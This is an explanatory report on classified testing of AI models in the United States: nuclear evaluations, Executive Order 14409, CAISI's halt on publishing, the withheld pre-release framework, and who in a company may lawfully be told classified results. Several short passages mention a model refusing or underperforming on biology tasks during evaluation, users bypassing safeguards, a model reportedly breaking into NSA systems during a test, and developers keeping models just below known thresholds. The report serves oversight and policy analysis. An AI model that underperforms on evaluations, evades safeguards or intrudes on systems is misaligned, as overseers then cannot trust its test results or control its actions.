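|---|---|---|---|---|
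| Strong model, poor grader | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| Weak model, good grader | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |

An overseer who sees only the 22% can't tell which case it is, though one model is three times as dangerous as the other by this measure. Someone would have to compare the grader's marks with the secret answers to estimate s and f.

Besides poor grading, a low score can also result from the model refusing to answer, or from testers giving it too little time or the wrong tools. Anthropic often tests versions without safeguards to reduce refusals, but it reported in the September card that one such version still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

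The 2025 card describes most of Anthropic's tests as "rule-out" evaluations. If a model scores below a set level, the company concludes that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This only works if a dangerous model would have scored higher, and a company without the classified answers can't be confident of that for nuclear weapon design.

### Are materials the real obstacle?

One reply is that none of this matters much, because a lack of knowledge isn't what stops most people from building a nuclear weapon. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, an extract from Gault's article, calls the manufacture of nuclear weapons "a solved problem" and notes that the original science is 80 years old. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on the sites that produced the nuclear material and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed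 the bombs. Gupta and colleagues reasoned similarly and tested illicit acquisition and smuggling, which they considered the main nuclear risk from non-experts.

This argument is convincing for individuals and small groups but weaker for governments, even those that don't yet have the special nuclear material a weapon needs. Producing that material takes a great deal of engineering knowledge, which a model might supply. Open tests can't measure a model's ability to do this well either, because Restricted Data also covers how the material is produced.

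Anthropic used to consider states explicitly. Its 2025 card included a higher threshold that applied to models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, including nuclear ones. If Anthropic dropped nuclear risk from its policy because the materials are so hard to get, an overseer could reasonably ask whether it had considered state programmes as well as amateurs.

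If materials are the main obstacle, open tests are more useful for judging the risk from small groups. A smuggling plan depends mostly on money, contacts, transport and border security, and experts can judge much of that without knowing how to design a weapon. The Amazon study is therefore probably better evidence about nuclear terrorism than a quiz on nuclear physics.

### What an overseer can conclude

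A bad result in an open test usually deserves more weight than a good one. If non-experts write clearly better smuggling plans with a model's help, or the model answers questions it is supposed to refuse, an overseer can press management to fix the problem without access to classified information. A good result may only mean the test was too easy to pass or the graders missed something.

Open tests can also show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, even if the graders are poor. When the same graders use the same questions, the difference between two models' scores is (s − f) times the difference between their true rates. With the poor grader in the table, s − f is 0.2, so a rise in the true rate from 20% to 60% would raise the score by only 8 percentage points. The overseer would see that the risk had grown but badly underestimate by how much. The comparison can fail altogether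 if the new model has improved in areas the graders don't understand.

Unclassified tests can't show that a model would be no real help in designing a nuclear weapon or producing the material for one. If management makes that claim from unclassified evidence alone, an overseer should ask which stages of weapon development the tests covered, who graded the answers, and whether the model's safeguards were turned off. Management should be able to answer these questions without revealing anything classified.

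## How did US testing of AI cyber capabilities become classified in 2026?

US government testing of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks became classified on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that had published some of its evaluations, stopped publishing around the same time. Officials have since withheld much more, including the rules for reviewing new models before release, and it isn't always clear whether they consider this material classified. The distinction matters to overseers because a company can usually show its directors an unclassified document that the public can't see.

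### Testing before the order

CAISI got access to models through agreements with companies, since no law required them to take part. In August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

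Some results still became public. In September 2025 both companies described about a year of work with CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. CyberScoop reported that government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. CAISI also published its own research, including an account of significant security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

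But CAISI was small and unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The White House was already becoming more involved. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the unit, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

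### What the order makes secret

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework through which companies could submit models for review. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency). It gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the head of the standards institute that includes CAISI, and didn't mention CAISI itself. The 2024 White House memorandum had put CAISI in charge of unclassified cyber testing, but Trump revoked that memorandum three days after signing the order. The leading role therefore passed from CAISI, which published some of its work, to the NSA, an intelligence agency whose work is mostly secret.

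The order explicitly classifies the testing process. It is less explicit about whether the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" is classified, although Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes it as classified too. The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting several other officials.

The text in the Federal Register is less clear about who decides what a company learns. It directs officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. The most natural reading is that the director determines the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, thought the director also decides when to share assessments. If Budd is right, one official decides both what counts as dangerous and which companies hear about it.

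A company may therefore learn that the government has designated its model without learning anything about the test. Suppose the NSA gives models 100 tasks and designates as "covered" any model that completes at least 40. A company told only that its model is covered wouldn't know whether the model had completed 41 tasks or 95, or which kinds of task it was good at. The company also couldn't run the same test on its next model. It would have to ask the government, and the framework exists partly to let companies do that.

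A participating company gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later still. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day period for government access, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

The order doesn't mention boards, trustees or safety committees. It directs officials to share assessments with developers and researchers, but doesn't specify who inside a company should receive them. Under a standard clause, the order creates no rights that a court could enforce, so a trustee couldn't rely on it to demand a result.

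### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Within ten days of the order, the government required Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its latest models, KIRO 7 reported. Anthropic confirmed this requirement in a statement on 12 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*. Forlini (2026) wrote in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had effectively taken Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls. These are legal limits on giving sensitive technology to foreign countries or people. Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it may have been able to comply only by cutting off nearly everyone.

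Fortune (2026) called this the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares weeks earlier and was last valued at more than $900 billion.

Section 3 of the June order includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or approval system for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and export controls rest on other laws. Any company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would have had Anthropic's experience in mind. The legal analysis on Mondaq similarly suggested that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

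Public knowledge of the government's reasons comes largely from press reports and commentary. According to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, the White House had wanted American companies and agencies to use advanced models to fix as many software flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. It reportedly changed course because unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models and because users could, in limited cases, bypass the safeguards on public ones.

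A secret test may also have influenced the decision. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, citing NSA head General Joshua Rudd, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The unnamed official in Finley's report said only that the model had identified vulnerabilities in that time. A trustee judging whether the restrictions were justified would want to know which account was correct, but the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

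Security specialists objected to the restrictions for reasons that did not depend on the test result. Katie Moussouris, an expert on how companies handle software flaws, said that any fix would make the model less useful to people defending computer systems, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the government's approach "closer to China than what I recognize as the United States". Other researchers said that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools.

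The restrictions were temporary. Forlini wrote in early August that the government had worked with Anthropic on the models' security before allowing them back on the market. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cyber model. The government was therefore already reviewing models before release while officials were still writing the rules for those reviews.

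### CAISI stops publishing

By the end of June, there were reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about these reports on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He didn't identify who gave the instruction. He noted that the instruction came soon after the executive order, but the order contains no instruction for CAISI to stop publishing.

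Budd didn't object to the NSA's new role and praised the agency's expertise in cybersecurity. The senator argued that the NSA and CAISI could work together, and that CAISI should publish "to the extent possible" because its research helps companies and independent testers improve their own work. CAISI had also warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models through its findings on DeepSeek. On this view, the halt is a loss even for people whose main concern is competition with China.

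Stopping publication doesn't make a result classified. If CAISI tests a Claude model using only unclassified material, it can still give Anthropic the result, and Anthropic's management can probably pass it on to the board, subject to any confidentiality agreement. But the board loses a check on management, because directors can no longer compare what executives say about a test with CAISI's published report, and may get only the executives' summary.

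In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

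Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the unit more attention and money. Both could be true, and an outside reviewer would gain little from a better-funded unit that doesn't publish.

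### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it didn't release the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with a wider group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process would get the details, leaving researchers, policymakers and allied governments to guess at the contents.

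Some of the contents leaked. People familiar with the discussions gave the following account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework applies to closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.
- During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.
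- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

Axios' account is unclear on whether the limits on access apply to the company's own employees. If they do, a safety committee might struggle to get further tests during those 30 days. An outside reviewer might find it even harder. The committee could wait until the review ended, but by then the company might be about to release the model to its trusted partners.

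Officials didn't seem to be treating the framework as classified at this stage. The order classifies only the testing process. A White House official told Axios that even if things were unclassified, the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It described a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its complaint, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In mid-September, officials released a first set of 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the fact that Kratsios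 and another technology official had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index:

| Records | Pages | Legal grounds for withholding |
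|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

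The national security ground is surprising because that exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified. By using it for the framework, the government implied that at least part of the document is classified. The framework may contain a classified passage, officials may have classified the document after the August remark, or the remark may have been about unclassified material in general. If the whole framework had been classified on 4 August, every company that reviewed the full text would have needed to send people with clearances.

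The level of classification is unclear from the government's letter. It refers to "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't match the definition of either Secret or Top Secret.

According to the government, the names in the messages about trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. A director of one of those companies could presumably ask management for the company's list. But if the government's reply is classified, the director might not be allowed to see which customers on it officials had approved.

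Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents available on 6 November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* said the refusal came despite the September agreement. A judge could still order the government to release some of the records, although courts usually defer heavily to officials on what would harm national security.

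### The cryptography findings

In the most recent case, the companies made the sensitive discoveries themselves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and proves who sent them. The companies wrote that the weaknesses had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers.

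The companies told the government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also brought their own move to post-quantum cryptography forward to the first half of 2027.

Nothing in the statement indicates that any of this is classified. The companies describe the restrictions as their own, and a company's discovery doesn't generally become a government secret because the company reports it. Nuclear-weapon information is the main exception. The NSA's own analysis, such as which government systems are exposed, could well be classified. On the public evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI can probably tell their directors what their researchers found, unless they have promised the government not to. The statement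 doesn't mention either company's board.

The companies also seem to have decided separately whether to publish each cryptography finding. Anthropic had already published work on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026). The results suggested that the underlying mathematics may be weaker than experts expected, but not weak enough to justify abandoning the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI said the unpublished weaknesses were unrelated. A board could reasonably ask how the companies made these decisions even if it couldn't follow the mathematics.

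The government's statements confused people. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a serious threat can be years away. But neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms, and rumours spread that widely used encryption was already broken. By the afternoon of 5 December, Bitcoin, which depends on one kind of cryptography, was more than 25% below its price four days earlier.

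*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the affair to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research.

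VandeHei likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. interstice (2026) copied the article to LessWrong and highlighted its claim that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. This might refer partly to the June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If it also refers to other models, the NSA has had a say over releases that goes well beyond the voluntary review in the order. Directors are supposed to supervise release decisions, but it isn't known whether the companies told them the NSA's reasons.

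### The argument over secrecy

The administration has defended its approach only briefly in public. In the lawsuit it cited national security, companies' confidential information and the privacy of internal deliberations. VandeHei's account adds the fear of Chinese theft. These are good reasons to keep the NSA's test questions secret, and probably the threshold too, since a developer could keep a model just below a known threshold.

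Security concerns don't justify hiding the result of every cyber test. Results from classified government systems could expose real weaknesses, but results from an artificial network built for testing would not expose those of any real organisation. The NSA could keep its most sensitive tests secret while CAISI published results from artificial networks, leaving out the attack methods. A director without a clearance could then question management about an official result, instead of knowing only that the government had designated the model as "covered".

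The administration's reasons for keeping the framework secret are even weaker. The seven-page document describes how companies submit models, and officials have discussed it with several competing companies. They could remove any part that would reveal the classified threshold, although the government maintains in the lawsuit that it can't separate out anything to release. Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether officials wanted secrecy for national security, to avoid outside input, or for some other reason.

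Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". His main complaint was that people can't evaluate rules they can't read. The non-profit Protect Democracy was also concerned about abuse of power. Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that openness might prevent.

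Allen overstated part of this case by writing that the process had no legal authority of any kind. The government needs much more authority to block a release than to invite companies to share a model voluntarily, so the argument is much stronger if VandeHei's report of rejected models is right. The government cites the withheld draft order from May on its legal authority, so releasing that order might settle part of the question.

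Others want a different system of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have evidence they can verify, rather than having to accept the outputs of advanced AI solely on faith in institutions. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a revised FRONTIER Act, which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as one of three major proposals, none of which is law. Such a regulator would have a clear legal basis, but it could still classify its results. A company's trustees would then be no better informed unless the law or the regulator let someone tell them.

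## Who in a company may lawfully be told a classified result?

Employees who hold the right clearance and need a classified test result for their work may lawfully hear it, and the chief executive often qualifies too. Most other directors, trustees and outside reviewers do not qualify, whatever their authority over the company, unless the agency that holds the result chooses to brief them itself. The details depend on which of two legal systems covers the information, and on security rules that the government wrote mainly for defence contractors.

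### Two systems of secrecy

Most US government secrets fall under President Obama's Executive Order 13526. An official may classify information under the order only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify information.
- The government owns or controls the information, or it comes from work done by or for the government.
- The information concerns a subject on the order's list, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security.
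- The official judges that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

The condition on ownership and control excludes a lot of private work. Officials generally can't use this order to classify a discovery that a company's researchers made without government money or secrets, even if the discovery is dangerous.

Nuclear-weapon information has its own classification system. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the category of Restricted Data. The current regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define it by subject, covering data on atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The category applies no matter who produced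 the data, so people often call such information "born secret".

In practice the regulations are less sweeping than that phrase suggests. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides otherwise. But if a private person or company generated it without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it needn't reveal any details.

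The regulations also limit what officials can classify as Restricted Data. The director weighs whether informed people already know the information and whether it would help terrorists or other countries get nuclear weapons, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. The regulations presume that basic physics is unclassified and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of the law or to prevent embarrassment, so they couldn't lawfully classify a test result just because it made a company or their own agency look careless.

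The Department of Energy's *zero based regulating* (2026), a rule due to take effect on 13 July, was meant to add expiry dates to many of the department's regulations, including these. The department could extend each date by up to five years at a time. In August, the Code of Federal Regulations still reserved decisions about private information for the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. If the regulations expired, the definition in the Atomic Energy Act would remain.

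### The Progressive case

The best-known test of whether the government can keep privately produced nuclear information secret came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and said the article drew on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data no matter where Morland had found the information.

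In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the article while the case continued. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

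One trial judge therefore provisionally accepted the government's theory, and no higher court decided whether the judge was right. An AI company resisting secrecy for its own nuclear research would face an unfavourable but weak precedent. The case also concerned publication to the general public. Judges might see less danger in a confidential briefing for a director, but the briefing would also have a weaker claim to free speech protection.

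### Which AI findings can the government classify?

| Information | Under Executive Order 13526 | As Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| A government tester's notes | Yes, if release could damage national security | Yes, if they reveal weapon design or how to produce the material |
| A company's own nuclear test | Generally not, unless it did the work for the government or used government secrets | Possibly, for some parts |
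| A model's output about weapon design | Generally only if it came from government work | Possibly, but no court has ruled |
| A company's own cyber finding | Generally not | No |

The tester's notes, including any marks on the model's answers, are the simplest case, because a government specialist produced them. People with access to Restricted Data must also avoid confirming or expanding on suspected secrets in published material, since their comments can do more damage than the original text. If a user published a model's answer about weapon design, a retired weapons scientist couldn't tell a trustee whether it was correct.

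In a company's own test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, the reference answers are the part most likely to be Restricted Data. The overall score probably isn't Restricted Data, because knowing that the model got 40% right reveals almost nothing about weapons. A breakdown by stage of weapon development might reveal more, particularly alongside the questions. If government specialists marked the answers, the score is partly the product of government work, and Executive Order 13526 could apply to it.

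A company unsure whether its test result is classified could ask the Energy Department. When an agency's classifier refers new information to the department's Office of Classification, the office has up to 90 days to decide, and everyone must protect the material as at least Secret in the meantime. The regulations describe this procedure for agencies and their contractors, but a company that asked would probably also have to keep the material from its uncleared directors while it waited.

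It is harder to tell whether a model's output is classified. Under the regulations, unclassified facts can become classified when someone combines them, and a large collection of unclassified material can be classified as a whole. A capable model can combine scattered facts for anyone who asks. If the output would help someone design a weapon, it seems to fit the definition of Restricted Data, even if no person wrote it and every source was public.

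Cyber findings are easier for companies to share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a contractor's independent discovery can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. The government must also own or control the discovery, at least in part, or have had a role in producing it.

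A contractor that believes its own discovery "may or should be classified" must protect it as if it were and ask the interested agency to decide. A cautious company could therefore be unable to tell its board about its own research while it waits, even if the agency eventually decides the research was never classified.

### Getting a company cleared

The same manual sets the conditions for a facility clearance, which a company needs before any of its employees can see classified information. The manual's rules also apply when an agency shares classified information with a cleared company outside a contract, so they cover voluntary model tests.

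A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a clearance, because the company can't apply for itself. The company must need the information to meet a government requirement, so wanting its board to understand the risks of its products isn't enough. It must also have been formed under US or tribal law and be located in the United States or its territories. Storing classified material requires separate approval, and without it employees may have to read documents at a government site.

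A trustee also can't apply for a clearance independently. A contractor submits requests for its own employees and consultants, and must keep the number to the minimum its classified work requires. The rules forbid using requests to build "a cache of cleared employees", so a company can't have several overseers cleared in case an evaluation later produces a serious finding.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* requires clearances for three roles: the senior management official, the facility security officer and the official who runs the insider threat programme. One employee may hold the last two posts. The senior management official is the employee with ultimate authority over the facility and must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". In a company with one main site, this is normally the chief executive.

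Other directors usually count as key managers because they can influence how the company is run. The government can either require each of them to hold a clearance or let the company exclude them from classified information. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution affirming that the director will not need classified access, will not have it, and can effectively be denied it. The resolution must also affirm that the director's position wouldn't allow them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A board can exclude a director from all classified information, or only from Secret or Top Secret material.

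This is sensible for a company that makes aircraft parts, where a director can judge the business without knowing what the aircraft does. It suits an AI company less well. The board would be recording in advance that a director has no need for classified information, when a later classified finding might be the best reason to stop a release. The company could still seek a clearance for an excluded director afterwards, but the release decision might not wait. (How contractors' boards deal with this in practice is a separate question.)

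Each year the senior management official must certify that the other key managers have been briefed on the company's inspection of its own security. Excluded directors can learn from this briefing whether staff stored classified material properly, but not what the material contained.

The rules are less clear about bodies outside the board. Anthropic's trustees don't manage the company, but they elect most of its directors, which could count as indirect influence over management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a separate legal entity from the operating company. The government decides on clearances for parents and subsidiaries separately, and a subsidiary may share classified information with its parent only if both are cleared and the parent needs it for classified work. If officials treated the Foundation as a parent, a single resolution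 could exclude the whole Foundation from classified information, even though its committee can delay a launch.

### Foreign owners and non-citizens

Foreign influence can make a company ineligible for a clearance. A foreign government, company or individual might, for instance, control board appointments and use that power over management to obtain classified information or disrupt classified work. A company applying for a clearance must resolve the problem before it can receive anything classified. A contractor that already has a clearance may keep it while negotiating a solution, provided no classified information appears to be at risk.

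The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has:

- If the owner has no right to a board seat, a board resolution promising to keep it away from classified information may be enough.
- If the owner is entitled to a seat but doesn't control the company, the company may need at least one outside director who is a cleared US citizen.
- If the owner does control the company, it may have to accept a minority of the board seats under a special agreement, or hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

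The arrangements for owners with board seats or control also require a permanent board committee of directors with clearances to ensure that the company protects classified information. The government is therefore used to cleared directors having a formal duty, but that duty does not include judging what the classified information implies for the company's products.

Citizenship also affects individual overseers. In rare cases, a non-citizen with unusual skills can get limited access for a particular contract, but never to Top Secret information or Restricted Data. So a foreign academic on a safety panel couldn't see a nuclear result through the company's clearance. A non-citizen on a body that elects directors might lead officials to ask whether the company is under foreign influence, although one member of five would have little power alone.

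### One finding's path through a company

Suppose a specialist at a national laboratory finds that a new model gives correct and useful advice on a difficult part of weapon design. The Energy Department treats the finding as Secret Restricted Data. The developer has a facility clearance, a seven-member board, and a trust of five people, one of whom has a clearance. It also pays an independent non-profit to review its risk assessments. (The company and the finding are invented.)

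The specialist can tell NNSA officials who have the right access and need the finding for their work. The NNSA can then tell company employees who have access to Restricted Data at the Secret level, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. That access normally requires the Energy Department's "Q" authorisation, and a Pentagon clearance doesn't automatically provide it. The NNSA could also decide to share less, as it has with Anthropic.

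If the employees do get the full finding, paraphrasing it doesn't make it safe to pass on, because a paraphrase of classified information is still classified. An ordinary email summarising the laboratory's finding for the head of safety would be a breach. They could send an unclassified recommendation, such as adding a safeguard, but only if it didn't reveal the finding.

The chief executive is the company's senior management official, so he or she already has a clearance and has a duty to stay informed about classified work. Although the chief executive is in charge of the employees who know the result, they can share it only after the Energy Department has also granted the chief executive access to Restricted Data.

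If two of the other six directors have the necessary access and the board has excluded the remaining four from it, the chief executive can't tell those four anything classified. Delaware law gives directors a right to inspect company records, but state law can't authorise a disclosure that federal law forbids.

The two directors with access still have to show a need to know. The Code of Federal Regulations defines this as needing the information for tasks essential to a classified contract or programme, and the person who holds the information decides whether a director meets that definition. A director could argue that deciding what to do about the finding is part of the test programme. That argument would be much stronger if the testing agreement required the company to act on serious findings. Without such a term, a careful security officer would ask the NNSA before briefing the directors.

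The chief executive could ask the whole board to delay the release without explaining why. Even telling the board that a classified finding exists might require permission, because officials can classify a finding's existence as well as its contents. The four excluded directors would then have to decide how far to trust the chief executive and their two colleagues.

The trust most likely won't receive the finding. The trustee with a clearance probably got it through another job and would need separate access to Restricted Data. The company can't request that access because the trustee is neither an employee nor a consultant. It could hire the trustee as a paid consultant on the classified work, but that would weaken the independence that makes a trustee useful. Electing directors also doesn't seem essential to a classified programme.

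Even if the NNSA briefed that trustee, the trustee couldn't share the result with the other four. The trustee could propose removing a director, but would have to ask the others to vote without knowing the reason. They might reasonably refuse, since they couldn't distinguish a grave warning from a misunderstanding or a personal grudge.

The outside reviewer, a non-profit, would find it even harder to qualify to receive the finding. It would need its own facility clearance, probably as a subcontractor, and its staff would need the finding for work under the government contract. Reviewing the company's published risk assessment wouldn't qualify as such work. A foreign reviewer could receive Restricted Data only under an international agreement. The company can't share the finding even with another federal agency, such as CAISI, unless the agency responsible for the information permits it.

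The government can still brief overseers directly. The industrial security rules expressly preserve each agency's power to give access to any individual it designates, subject to other laws. The NNSA could therefore brief all five trustees, but the Atomic Energy Act generally requires a background investigation first. Temporary clearances exist for urgent cases, but a person needs at least a final Secret clearance to see Restricted Data. A trustee who has never held one is unlikely to be briefed within days.

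The company can also dispute the classification. Anyone with access to Restricted Data who thinks officials have classified something improperly is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, without fear of retaliation. The agency has 60 days to give an initial response, and the challenger can appeal if there is no response after 180 days. An uncleared trustee can also propose declassification, but has to describe the information, which is difficult for someone who has never seen it.

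### Penalties for telling the wrong person

The penalties for disclosing Restricted Data depend heavily on intent:

- A person who discloses it intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life, under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*. This applies even to someone who came to possess the data unlawfully.
- A person who has reason to believe that someone will use the data in one of those ways faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*.
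- A contractor or contractor's employee who knowingly tells an unauthorised person faces a fine of up to $12,500 under another section of the U.S. Code. This section also covers anyone who conspires to receive the data.

A chief executive who told a trustee out of concern for public safety would probably face the $12,500 fine rather than the longer prison terms, though a prosecutor might argue otherwise if the trustee had close foreign ties. A trustee who arranged the conversation could also be liable. For ordinary classified information, the main risk is prosecution under the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years in prison for wilfully giving defence secrets to someone not entitled to them.

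Companies face separate penalties. A company with an Energy Department contract or agreement can owe up to $100,000, before adjustments for inflation, for each security violation by it or its employees, according to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2282b*. That is a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Losing its facility clearance would do far more harm, because the company would have to give up its classified work. The employee responsible would probably also lose their clearance, and with it their job on the programme.

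### What remains untested

There appears to be no public ruling on whether an AI model's output can be Restricted Data. A court would have to decide whether the broad definition covers text that a machine assembled from public sources. It would also have to decide how to treat output that is partly wrong, since the government couldn't publicly identify the correct parts without revealing them.

Someone could also argue that the files containing a model are themselves classified if the model can reliably produce Restricted Data, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything, including electronic data, that "contains or reveals" classified information. If that argument succeeded, the company would have trouble lawfully running the model on ordinary servers, let alone selling access to it. Officials have not publicly taken this position, and the need for a written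 decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would give a company a good defence. Companies still have a reason to be careful about how they confirm that a model can produce nuclear secrets.

It is also uncertain whether overseeing a company can ever create a need to know. The definition fits engineers on a contract better than trustees. But an agency could write oversight into a test programme, for example by requiring the company's safety committee to review serious findings. The committee's members would then need the results to do a job the government had given them.

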